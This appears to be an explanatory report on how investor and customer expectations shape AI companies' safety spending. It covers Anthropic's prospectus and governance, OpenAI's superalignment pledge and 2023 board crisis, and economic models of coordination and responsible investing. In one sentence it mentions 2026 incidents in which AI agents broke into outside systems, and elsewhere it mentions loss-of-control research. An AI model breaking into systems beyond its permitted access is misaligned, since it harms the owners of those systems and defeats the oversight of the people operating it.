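# Investor and customer expectations and safety spending at AI companies

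## What do AI labs spend on safety, and who decides?

Safety spending is the money, staff and computing power that an AI company uses, and the delay it accepts, to make harm from its models less likely or less severe. These companies, often called labs or developers, train general-purpose AI systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which write text and computer code and can carry out long tasks with little supervision. Training and running these systems takes very large amounts of computing hardware, which the labs pay for partly with customers' fees and partly with investors' capital. The labs therefore depend on both groups, and each may have views on how much a lab should give up for safety.

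The law mostly lets AI companies decide how much to spend on safety. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the second *International AI Safety Report* that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law. They counted 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety policy in 2025, which sets out how a developer will test and safeguard its most capable models. These policies describe procedures but generally don't set a budget.

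### The four forms of safety spending

The simplest form of safety spending is money, which goes to wages, outside testers, security contractors and grants to academics. Staff are worth counting separately because skilled researchers are scarce. A lab can also raise its safety spending without hiring anyone, by moving engineers from product work to security, as happened after the incidents of 2026 in which AI agents broke into outside systems. Labs spend computing power on safety researchers' experiments, on testing models before release, and on any monitoring software that runs alongside them afterwards.

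Delay means that a lab trains or releases a model later than it could have. For example, Anthropic put off training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Anthropic disclosed the delay in its October 2026 prospectus (Form S-1), which companies file with the US securities regulator before they first sell shares to the public.

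The forms overlap, so adding them up would count some things twice. A researcher counts towards both headcount and salaries, and rented chips count as both computing power and a bill. Delay would be undercounted, because revenue lost to a late release doesn't appear as an expense in the accounts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the amended prospectus that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16,956 million. If a late release had cost the company 1% of that, it would have lost about $170 million.

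A harder problem is that some safety work also improves the product. A business that uses a model to write software wants it to make few mistakes and to resist strangers' attempts to trick it into leaking data. A lab that cared only about sales would still pay for a good deal of work on reliability and resistance to misuse. Other work mainly protects people who will never buy the product. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. An ordinary business customer gains little from these safeguards, and may be slightly worse off when they block a harmless question about biology. Research into loss of control, where AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, also mostly benefits people who aren't customers.

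Safety spending that serves customers is hard to separate from spending that protects the public. A defence against misuse can protect a paying customer from fraud and a stranger from a cyberattack. Research into a model's internal workings may reveal ordinary faults that annoy users as well as behaviour that would endanger the public. Bengio and colleagues class reliability failures and loss of control together as malfunctions. That grouping makes sense for a list of risks, but customers bear much of the harm from unreliable answers, while loss of control could harm almost anybody. A single total for "safety" spending would combine work on both problems.

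### Externality, safety premium and equilibrium

In an example with invented figures, several restaurants share walls, and a sprinkler system would cost each owner $10,000 a year. It would save the owner $6,000 a year in expected fire damage and save the neighbours another $8,000, because fires spread. The total benefit of $14,000 exceeds the cost, but the owner counts only the $6,000 and does not buy the sprinklers. The neighbours' $8,000 is an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction.

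Now suppose that diners care about fire safety but can't see from their table whether the kitchen has sprinklers. If their belief that it does brings the owner more than $4,000 a year in extra profit, the sprinklers pay for themselves. Similarly, a safety premium is the extra revenue a developer earns because customers believe its models are safer. Whether a safer lab gets a higher share price is a separate question, which SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* treated in June 2026 as the test that Anthropic's stock listing would set.

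In an equilibrium, nobody gains by changing course alone, given what the others do. If diners assume that no kitchen in the row has sprinklers and never ask, nobody installs them, because an owner who did would earn no premium and be $4,000 a year worse off. If diners instead expect sprinklers and avoid any restaurant without them, every owner keeps them, since removing the system saves $10,000 but loses more than that through fire damage and lost business. The cost of sprinklers and the risk of fire are the same in both cases, and only the diners' expectations differ. The row without sprinklers is in a low-safety equilibrium, meaning that owners spend little on safety although another equilibrium with more spending is possible.

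To find out whether AI labs are in such a state, one needs to know who controls their safety budgets and how large those budgets are.

### Who can raise or cut the budget

Executives set budgets from day to day, and at some labs the chief executives are also founders. Anthropic offers the clearest view of who has power over the executives, because it had to describe its ownership before it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company belonging to the seven co-founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of financially disinterested trustees, elects a majority of the board, which is four of the seven directors according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

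Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires it to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The law allows directors to accept lower profits for the sake of safety, but it doesn't set a minimum they must spend on it.

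In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders will largely run the company for as long as enough of them stay. Employees hold a class of stock with votes on certain limited matters, and in his reading the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. To him, the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, Anthropic's safety budget depends more on its founders' beliefs than one would expect from the Trust's board majority.

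Investors have little formal say at Anthropic. Each ordinary share carries one vote, but the holders cannot outvote the founders. The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) goes further, saying that public shareholders will have no voice at all in how the company is run. Investors can still refuse to buy shares. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its public offering, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The Tech Portal reports that it had also committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. At the end of September it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. With obligations on that scale, the company may need to raise capital again, and investors' opinions will then count despite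 their lack of effective votes.

Large customers have similar influence because they can take their business elsewhere. Rijo reports that about 250 customers each brought Anthropic more than $10 million in revenue over twelve months. But customers do not always want more safety. In late February 2026, the US Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. According to SAN, the Defense Secretary said this was because Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had refused to remove safeguards from its model. A government can thus push safety spending down as a customer, though it can also raise it by passing laws. Staff can also influence safety spending by refusing work or resigning publicly.

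Who decides on safety spending differs at other labs. Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, so its safety budget is a small part of a much larger company's plans.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes Amodei as promising, on the day of the listing, that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident in the safety of its systems and would not bend to business or political pressure. That promise is hard to reconcile fully with Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus three weeks earlier. He thought that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that it would slow development only if the whole industry did. Amodei has the authority to keep his promise, but he did not commit a specific sum in the quoted remarks, so outsiders have little to hold him to.

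### What is known of the amounts

The best-known figure comes from a promise OpenAI made in July 2023, when it announced a team to work on "superalignment", the problem of keeping AI systems much more intelligent than people under human direction. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike, a researcher, led the team. OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date to this work over four years. Because the amount was fixed, it became a smaller share of OpenAI's total computing power as the company acquired more hardware.

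Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his group had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team never came near the pledged 20%. It also reported that nobody had settled how to calculate the share, so the pledge could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or a small amount at first and most of it at the end. These accounts come from people inside or close to a team that had lost an argument over resources, but they agree with one another, and OpenAI did not publish the usage figures that would settle the matter.

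Staff counts are no more reliable. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people at the company working on the long-term risks of highly capable AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. His estimate left out employees who protected existing products against misuse. Stephen McAleese estimated in September 2025 that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety worldwide, but that total is little guide to staffing at any single lab.

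The best figures for 2026 include safety spending but don't list it separately. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) says Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Of this, $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use, which would include computing for safety research. If safety work used 1% of that sum, it cost about $59 million in six months. If it used 20%, the share in OpenAI's old pledge, it cost nearly $1.2 billion. Outsiders have no good way to narrow this range, because Anthropic runs its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it divides that power.

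None of these figures can be directly compared with another. OpenAI promised a share of its hardware, Kokotajlo and McAleese counted people using different definitions, and Tom's Hardware worked from a company's bills. Converting a headcount into dollars would require knowing the researchers' pay and, more importantly, how many chips each of them uses, since a team of 20 with generous access to hardware may cost more than a team of 100 without it.

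### Does any lab report safety as a separate cost?

No AI developer appears to publish a safety budget. Tom's Hardware describes three main costs in Anthropic's prospectus: serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Safety research would fall mostly under research and development. Neither Tom's Hardware nor Rijo mentions a separate line for safety. The filing is more than 300 pages long, so they could have left one out, but a safety budget from a company that presents itself as putting safety first would probably have made news. OpenAI has not yet listed its shares, so it has published no comparable accounts. Alphabet and Meta report research and development spending for the whole company.

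Accounting practice allows labs to report safety spending separately. According to Rijo, Anthropic gave figures for two specific items to explain its third-quarter operating loss: $5.0 billion for computing power under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion in charges for a programme that matches donations. Safety spending would be harder to define, and a lab could relabel product work as safety to look generous. Even so, a figure with a stated definition, reported every quarter, would show whether spending was rising or falling.

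Without one, nobody outside a lab can test whether its safety spending falls when money is short or rises when investors ask for more. And nobody can check whether labs that spend a larger share of revenue on safety keep customers longer or raise capital on better terms. Researchers have to rely on indirect signs, such as published policies, delayed releases, contracts and resignations.

Rijo reports that Anthropic has added a warning to its amended prospectus that it may "imminently" meet a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up progress. The threshold is set in the company's frontier safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and crossing it would bring extra safety rules into force. Anthropic's safety spending should then rise, but investors could not tell from its accounts in their present form whether it had.

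## How can safety spending depend on what investors and customers expect of each other?

AI labs might spend little on safety even when their investors and customers would both prefer more. This can happen if investors won't pay for safety until they expect customers to reward it, while customers won't look for it until they expect investors to have paid.

### A worked example

This example uses invented figures. Many labs of equal size each have one main investor and a similar mix of customers. Each lab could run a safety programme that costs 10. Customers who ask for the programme check whether the lab has it and pay more if it does. If a share x of customers ask, the programme earns the lab 20x, so the investor gains 20x − 10. Investors therefore back the programme only when x is above 1/2.

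Checking a lab takes each customer staff time worth 4. If the lab has the programme, the check is worth 8 to the customer, net of any higher price, because the customer can then trust the model with more valuable work. If the lab doesn't have it, the staff time is wasted. Customers write their purchasing rules, and investors settle budgets, before either group sees what the other has done. When a share y of investors back the programme, a customer has a chance y of finding it and expects to gain 8y − 4. Customers therefore check only when y is above 1/2.

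| Share of the other group that acts | Investor's gain from backing the programme | Customer's gain from asking for it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −4 |
| 1/4 | −5 | −2 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 4 |

Backing the programme and asking for it are strategic complements, meaning that each choice becomes more worthwhile when more people make the same choice or the other one. In this example, investors gain more from backing the programme when more customers ask for it, and customers gain more from asking when more investors back it. Other investors matter to an investor only because they affect what customers do.

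There are two equilibria, one in which no investors or customers act and one in which they all do. When nobody acts, an investor who funded the programme alone would lose 10, and a customer who asked alone would lose 4. When everybody acts, an investor who withdrew would give up 10, and a customer who stopped checking would give up 4. Both equilibria are stable because small departures from them die out. For example, if 10% of customers started asking while no investor acted, the programme would earn 2 and cost 10. Investors would still not fund it, and those customers would soon stop paying for checks that found nothing.

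There is also an unstable equilibrium in which exactly half of each group acts. Everyone then gains zero from acting, so nobody has a reason to switch. If the share of investors who act rose to 60%, a customer would gain 0.8 by asking, so more customers would ask and more investors would follow until everybody acted. If the share fell to 40%, a customer would lose 0.8 by asking, and both groups would drop out until nobody acted. A shock such as a serious incident could move the market from one outcome to the other if it pushed both shares past one half. If it pushed only one share past that point, the result would depend on which group reacted faster.

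Both groups prefer the equilibrium in which everybody acts, because each investor then gains 10 and each customer gains 4, while nobody gains anything if nobody acts. Yet neither group moves first. An investor who goes first pays 10 for a programme that nobody asks about, and a programme at one lab among many hardly changes a customer's odds of finding a safe lab. A customer who goes first is in the same position. Talking could help, because nobody in the example gains by misleading the others, but the message would have to convince more than half of each group.

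The assumption of many small labs may overstate the problem's difficulty. If one lab served 60% of customers and they could see that it had the programme, a customer would expect to gain 8 × 0.6 − 4, or 0.8, by asking. That lab's investor could then shift the whole market alone, and would profit from doing so. A few firms build the most capable AI models, so a single large lab or a handful of large buyers might be enough to shift the market.

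### Leadership among rival firms

Two economics papers, neither of which models AI labs, analyse related problems in corporate social responsibility, meaning what firms do for social or environmental ends beyond profit. *Strategic Leadership in Corporate Social Responsibility* (Albuquerque and Cabral, 2022) models two competing firms that each choose between an old, dirty technology and a clean one that is cheap only if both adopt it. One of the paper's examples is electric cars, since charging stations become common only when several manufacturers switch.

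In the paper's numerical illustration, with profits multiplied by 72 to give whole numbers, each firm earns 4 if both keep the old technology and 6 if both switch. A firm that switches alone has such high costs that it earns nothing, while its rival takes the whole market and earns 9. Keeping the old technology is therefore more profitable whatever the other firm does. It earns a firm 9 instead of 6 if the rival switches, and 4 instead of 0 if the rival doesn't. So both firms keep it and earn 4, although both would rather earn 6. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A well-meaning leader doesn't solve the problem, because a firm that switched alone would lose its customers to the rival.

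Albuquerque and Cabral then add an earlier step, in which each firm can commit to a mission that values the clean technology for its own sake. This value must be between 3 and 4 on the same scale for a committed firm to want to do whatever its rival does. If it is 3.5 and the rival has switched, the committed firm values switching at 9.5 (6 in profit plus 3.5) and staying with the old technology at 9, so it prefers to switch too. If the rival hasn't switched, the committed firm values switching at only 3.5 and staying at 4, so it prefers to stay.

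The game with this extra step has three equilibria. In the first, neither firm commits and both keep the old technology; in the second, both commit and switch; in the third, both commit but neither switches. Profit-maximising firms prefer the second, and a leader can select it by committing first. The leader risks little, because it doesn't have to switch until the rival has also committed, and the rival can raise its own profit from 4 to 6 by following. By contrast, the first investor in the worked example has to spend 10 before finding out whether customers respond.

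In another version of the model, firms choose what wages to pay, and customers can't easily tell which firm pays well. Customers judge the industry by its worst employer, so a firm attracts no extra demand if it is the only one to raise wages. This version has the same three equilibria. AI labs would face a similar problem if customers couldn't tell a careful lab from a careless one.

Strategic complements don't always produce a trap. Albuquerque and Cabral also study two firms in a supply chain that can each invest in staying open during a disruption. The investments are complements, but each firm gains by committing to the mission whatever the other does, so it doesn't matter who leads. Safety investments may not be complements at all. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a model of AI providers and their business customers, the businesses invest less when the provider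 invests more.

In Albuquerque and Cabral's model, leadership works only if firms can bind themselves to a mission. They acknowledge that many sceptics think mission statements commit firms to nothing, but they think prominent statements help somewhat, as do directors and chief executives with a reputation for responsibility. The Los Angeles Times, for example, counted 42 uses of the term "Company Purpose" in Anthropic's preliminary prospectus, alongside a warning that the company could not assure investors it would achieve that purpose. The founders' voting control probably binds Anthropic more firmly than the wording does, but it binds the company to whatever the founders want, which could change.

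### Investing and buying together

*Responsible Investment and Responsible Consumption* (Hakenes and Schliephake, 2022) is more relevant to the relationship between investors and customers. It models households that both invest in an industry and buy its product, which harms outsiders. Some households are willing to give something up to reduce the harm, and they can do so by investing less in the industry, buying less from it, or both.

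If responsible households only buy less or only invest less, other people's responses partly undo the effect. When they buy less, the price falls and other households buy more. When they invest less, the industry produces less, so the price and the return on investment rise, and other investors put more money in. The two steps push prices and returns in opposite directions, so if responsible households cut both in the same proportion, prices and returns stay where they were and nobody else has a reason to adjust.

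The 2021 draft of Hakenes and Schliephake's *Responsible Investment and Responsible Consumption* gives a formula and illustrative figures that show how much of responsible households' restraint others can offset. A third of households are responsible, and without any restraint the industry produces 1.2 units. If each responsible household buys 0.4 units less, the cut that is best for these households as a group, this removes 0.133 units of demand. By the paper's formula, however, production falls by only 0.08, because other households buy more. If responsible households each reduce their investment by 0.4 instead, production falls by about 0.053. If they do both, it falls by the full 0.133.

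These effects add up in Hakenes and Schliephake's model, so a household that only buys less still reduces the harm, though wastefully. The worked example is different because a customer who asks for safety achieves nothing when no investor has funded it. According to the abstract of the version that *Management Science* later published, *Responsible Investment and Responsible Consumption*, combining the steps helps even where responsible investing alone would have a negligible effect.

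Each household in this model would also rather leave the sacrifice to others, even if it were certain that they would make it, because its own sacrifice would barely change the total harm but would leave it worse off. Hakenes and Schliephake therefore assume that responsible households can coordinate, and they look at ways to enforce the agreement. Taxes on investment and consumption can work if they are cheap to administer. Peer pressure is cruder. With the draft's figures, it becomes worth using only when at least half of all households belong to the group, and the group then gives up the product and the investment entirely.

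Timing also makes promises harder to keep. By the time a customer chooses whether to buy, the firm has already made the product. Someone who buys shares on the stock exchange usually pays another shareholder, not the firm. A promise to buy or invest responsibly influences a firm only if the firm hears of it and believes it before making its plans.

The mechanism implies that if investors withhold money from AI labs while customers keep buying, less scrupulous investors will earn high returns. But a pension fund that holds a lab's shares and a bank that uses its models are usually different organisations, so they would find it harder to coordinate than a single household that both invests and buys. Also, responsible households in the main model shrink a harmful industry, whereas people who want safer AI often want a lab to change how it works.

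### When responsible investing changes nothing

Arnold (2023), in *On the neutrality of socially responsible investing*, sets out three conditions that together leave such investing with no effect on prices or production:

- Investors can get any pattern of payoffs they want from assets that raise no ethical concerns for them.
- What people own doesn't affect which goods they prefer to buy.
- Firms maximise value for their existing shareholders.

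Arnold's conclusion that ethical investing makes no difference when people adopt it also requires that some investors don't care about the ethics of what they hold, and that ethical investors' demand for good shares is limited. Suppose many funds refuse to hold a lab's shares because of its safety record. They buy other assets that would pay out in the same circumstances, and indifferent investors buy the lab's shares at the old price. The lab can raise money on the same terms as before, so it has no reason to change its plans.

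Financial markets don't fully meet the payoff condition. But Arnold shows that responsible investing is still neutral if each shunned share has a perfect substitute, and nearly neutral if each has a close one. Shares in a chipmaker or a rival lab might substitute for shares in an AI lab, depending on how closely their returns move together. Responsible investing does have an effect in Hakenes and Schliephake's model, because investors dislike risk and can't perfectly replace the risky industry. They acknowledge that it would have no effect if there were no risk or if investors didn't mind it.

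The evidence Arnold reviews is mixed. In one prominent study, Teoh, Welch and Wazzan found that the events leading to the US Anti-Apartheid Act of 1986, which banned new loans and investments in South Africa, did not hurt the South African stock market. Other researchers find that shares that ethical investors avoid earn higher returns, which suggests that avoiding them raises those companies' cost of capital.

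Under Arnold's conditions, responsible investors change what firms do if they also change what they buy, so the customer side of the worked example is important. Existing owners can also order a firm to accept lower profits, but Arnold notes that an outsider could then buy the firm cheaply, restore the profitable policy and keep the difference. He therefore expects responsible policies to be more common where companies are protected from takeovers. Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the votes, so a hostile bidder couldn't take over the company.

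The investors in the worked example are owners who decide whether their lab pays for the programme. A fund that only prefers the shares of safe labs has much less power, and under Arnold's conditions it has none.

### Accounts that don't depend on mutual expectations

Safety spending may pay for itself. Suppose the programme in the worked example also prevented breakdowns that would cost the lab 12, whether or not customers asked about it. An investor would then gain at least 2 in every case, so all investors would back the programme. Customers would learn to expect it, and the equilibrium in which nobody acts would disappear.

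Studies of ordinary companies give this account some support. In *Corporate Social Responsibility and Firm Risk*, Albuquerque, Koskinen and Zhang (2019) propose that responsible firms have more loyal customers, which lets them charge higher margins and makes their profits less sensitive to recessions. They tested this on 28,578 yearly observations of US firms from 2003 to 2015. Firms with higher responsibility scores had higher market values, and their share prices were slightly less sensitive to the market. A score one standard deviation higher went with a sensitivity about 1% below average. Responsible firms may differ in other ways, so the researchers also predicted each firm's score from the politics of its home state and found consistent results. This strengthens the evidence, although a state's politics could be related to its companies' risk in other ways.

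The effect on risk is small, and the scores cover matters such as diversity and the environment, which have little to do with the safety of AI models. The theory also assumes that customers spend a fixed share of their budget on responsible firms' products, so every new responsible firm takes revenue from the others. Responsibility therefore becomes less profitable as it spreads, the reverse of the pattern in the worked example. If AI worked this way, only some labs would sell safety, to the customers who valued it.

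Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that safety attracts customers. He told Fortune that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that such models are also necessary to avoid disaster, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). He had an obvious interest in saying so. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) argues more cautiously that a lab which releases risky models could lose its users' trust, so its incentive to spend on safety may be stronger than short-term competition suggests.

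A rival explanation is that founders decide how much to spend on safety regardless of what investors and customers expect. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had spent very little of the $141 billion it had raised by October 2026, and its cash flow in the first half of the year was positive. Founders with that much money and a majority of the votes could fund a large safety programme without asking anyone. In the worked example, they would set y themselves. If founders who controlled more than half the market funded the programme whatever it earned, customers would ask for it and the trap would disappear. Customers' requests would make no difference if founders refused to fund it under any circumstances, however much it earned.

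Investors may have little influence even when nobody outvotes them, because people who dislike a company's mission can invest elsewhere. Albuquerque and Cabral note that shareholders sort themselves between firms this way. A founder's decision can still depend on expectations. Amodei based his argument to Fortune on beliefs about both danger and what customers want, and his spending decisions alone wouldn't show which mattered more. Anthropic may also need to raise capital again, so its founders can't ignore investors for ever.

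The most pessimistic explanation is that harms to outsiders keep safety spending low whatever anyone expects. Suppose the programme earned the lab 8x instead of 20x and also spared outsiders harm worth 30. Even if every customer asked, the investor would pay 10 to earn 8, so no change in beliefs would make the programme profitable, although society as a whole would benefit from it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, argues that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are spread thinly, arrive late or are hard to trace to their source, as many harms from AI are. When someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person without consent, for example, the harm to the victim doesn't appear in the developer's accounts. The 2025 edition compares such harms to pollution. It also notes that governments tend to rescue organisations whose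 failure would endanger the economy or national security, which could make a very large lab less afraid of a disaster. Its evidence on spending was indirect, because direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking at the time. Competition between labs could make the problem worse, since delay gives rivals time to catch up.

### How to tell a coordination failure from an externality

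The best test would be whether higher safety spending lasted after a temporary push ended. Suppose large customers and investors agreed to ask for safety programmes and fund them for two years, with penalties for anyone who dropped out. If the worked example is right, everyone would carry on after the penalties lapsed, because an investor who stopped would lose 10 and a customer who stopped would lose 4. If the problem is instead a plain externality, and the programme costs 10 but earns at most 8, an investor would save 2 by stopping, so spending would fall back unless a law or subsidy kept it up.

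| Account | Would investors fund the programme if sure that customers would ask? | What happens when the temporary agreement ends? |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations hold spending down | Yes | Spending stays up |
| Safety pays for itself | Yes, and they already do | Spending stays as high as it was before |
| Founders decide | The founders' own views settle it | Spending returns to what the founders want |
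| Harms to outsiders hold spending down | No | Spending falls back |

The test works only if the costs and benefits of safety stay the same throughout. If two years of practice cut the programme's cost from 10 to 7, an investor earning 8 would carry on even though the original problem was an externality. A new law or new evidence of danger would confuse the result in the same way.

Researchers could also survey investors and customers using the question in the table's middle column. They would ask investors what they would fund if most customers were certain to ask, and ask customers the matching question. This would be quick and cheap, but people often promise more than they do. A better survey would include a binding offer, such as a contract that takes effect only once enough customers and investors have signed. If people still refused to sign, low expectations of each other would be an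 unlikely explanation.

Competitors' behaviour offers weaker evidence. In Albuquerque and Cabral's prisoner's dilemma, a rival takes customers from the company that acts first, while in their coordination game the rival follows it. If one large lab visibly raised its safety spending and others matched it without any legal obligation, that would support the coordination account. But the others might have learned something about the danger, or hoped to prevent regulation. Albuquerque and Cabral also point out that a shareholder who sincerely wants responsible conduct may behave identically to one who wants it only for profit.

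Both problems can exist at once. Suppose that, in the original worked example, a further programme would cost 25 and spare outsiders harm worth 40, but earn the lab nothing. A successful push would move the market to the equilibrium in which every lab runs the programme costing 10, but no investor would fund the one costing 25. A lasting rise in spending would therefore show that expectations had been holding some spending back, but labs could still be spending much less than is best for society.

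## Do investors reward safety spending or punish it?

Investors can reward a lab for safety spending by paying more for its shares, or punish it by paying less or refusing to invest. Those with voting shares can also vote. A lab's employees are often investors too. Investors have shown considerable power over labs since 2023, but almost nothing they have done shows their view of safety separately from their other concerns.

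### How investors influence a lab

When a company sells new shares at a lower price, its existing owners give up more of the company to raise the same sum. In its November 2026 listing, Anthropic issued about 956 million new shares at $83 each, according to Hindustan Times. If investors had disliked its safety spending and paid a fifth less per share, it would have had to issue about 240 million more shares to raise the same amount, or just under 2% of the roughly 13 billion outstanding. A lower price therefore only mildly punishes a company that sells a small part of itself at a time, although it also reduces the wealth of founders and staff.

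Votes give investors less influence where founders hold most of them, as they do at Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta. Threatening to withhold the next funding round works best on a lab that is running out of cash, because a lab with several years of money in the bank can ignore the threat.

Employees who hold shares have a financial reason to dislike delays that lower the share price. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), Anthropic's seven co-founders own about 10% of the company, worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price, and observers expected the listing to make thousands of current and former employees millionaires on paper. Former employees and others familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people (*Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026).

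A listing can also weaken this financial pressure, because employees who have sold some shares can better afford to resign over safety. Anthropic let some employees and insiders sell part of their holdings from the first day of trading. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, each sold shares worth more than $280 million to the banks that managed the offering, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*.

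### OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, and its duty was to the organisation's mission of benefiting humanity. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board. Investors had no formal way to overrule the directors.

On Friday 17 November, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Greg Brockman, whom the board had removed as chairman, resigned the same day. Microsoft and other investors pressed the board to bring Altman back. Semafor reported that weekend that Microsoft had handed over only a fraction of its latest $10 billion investment, much of it as credit for cloud computing, so it could still withhold resources that OpenAI needed.

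On Monday Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat on the board, which it gave up in July 2024.

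The employees had money at stake. Before the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. But many were also loyal to Altman or angry that the board would not explain its decision, and the letter doesn't show which motive mattered most.

The evidence is mixed for the view that money won out over safety in this episode. Some commentators held that view partly because two of the directors had ties to groups concerned about AI risk. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events for OpenAI and concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust, and that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had repeatedly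 given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. By her account, safety oversight was part of the dispute, but neither side described the dispute as being about the safety budget.

The crisis shows that investors without votes can defeat a board if the staff are willing to leave and another company, in this case Microsoft, can offer them jobs and computers. Investors and staff could use the same threat to demand more safety spending, if they wanted it.

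### When can responsible investors change what a firm does?

*A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment* (Oehmke and Opp, 2019) finds that investors who care about social harm can change a firm's behaviour by helping it grow. In the paper's model, a firm can use a dirty production method or a clean one that costs more but does less harm. The owner has limited money and needs outside investors, who can't claim all the revenue because an owner with too small a stake would stop making an effort.

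In an example with invented figures, each unit a lab produces brings in 130 on average and costs 100 by a fast method or 110 by a careful one. The owner must keep 50 of the revenue from each unit to stay motivated, so ordinary investors can count on at most 80 per unit and will put up no more than that. The lab must cover the rest, which is 20 per unit for the fast method and 30 for the careful one. If it has 600 of its own money, it can produce 30 units by the fast method or 20 by the careful one.

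In the model, ξ is the owner's required share, π is the profit per unit and A is the lab's own money. The lab can produce at most A ÷ (ξ − π) units, where A is 600 and ξ is 50. The fast method earns a profit of 30 per unit, so the lab can produce 600 ÷ 20 = 30 units. The careful method earns 20 per unit, so it can produce only 600 ÷ 30 = 20. The higher profit makes each unit more valuable and also lets the lab borrow more.

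Now suppose that each unit harms outsiders by 50 if the lab makes it fast and by 5 if it makes it carefully. A large responsible fund offers to pay whatever the lab still needs to make 30 units carefully. These units cost 3,300. The lab pays 600 and ordinary investors pay 2,400, so the fund pays the remaining 300, which it will not get back.

| Method and funding | Units | Lab's profit | Fund's loss | Harm to outsiders |
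|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, ordinary investors only | 30 | 900 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Careful, ordinary investors only | 20 | 400 | 0 | 100 |
| Careful, with the responsible fund | 30 | 900 | 300 | 150 |

The fund's offer makes the careful method as profitable for the lab as the fast one, so the lab would choose the careful method if the offer were slightly better. The fund loses 300 and prevents harm of 1,350. Compensating the lab for making 20 units carefully, without funding growth, would have cost the fund 500. Paying for growth is cheaper because each extra unit costs the fund 30 but earns the owner 50.

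Oehmke and Opp identify three conditions that this result needs:

- The responsible investors must care about harm from firms they don't own. A fund that only wants its own holdings to be clean would do better to stay away, and ordinary investors would then pay for the fast method.
- The firm must be short of money for clean production. Otherwise the offer of more capital is worth little to it.
- Responsible investors must have enough capital. In the example, a fund that could afford to lose only 200 would not change the lab's choice.

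When the first condition fails, responsible investing changes nothing, as in Arnold's work on neutrality. The condition also matters when a responsible fund chooses firms, because Oehmke and Opp rank investments partly by the harm that would have happened without them. A fund may therefore achieve more by investing in a reckless firm than in a careful one. If Anthropic's founders would pay for safety anyway, an investor who buys its shares because of that spending prevents little harm.

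The model also suggests that a ban on the dirty method could be worse for society than a deal between the two kinds of investor. In the example, a ban would leave the lab making 20 units carefully, because the fund would no longer need to pay it to avoid the dirty method. Each careful unit is worth 15 to society after costs and harm, so the ban produces 300 of social value and the deal produces 450. This assumes that making more units carefully is always good. People who think that even careful labs are building dangerous systems would reject that assumption, and in their view the fund's money would make things worse.

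### Do these conditions hold for AI labs?

The leading labs don't look short of money. Investors ordered about six times as many Anthropic shares as were available, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). Anthropic could probably have sold many more shares at the same price without making any promises about safety. It also raised $26 billion in a private share sale alongside the offering. OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Mint (2026).

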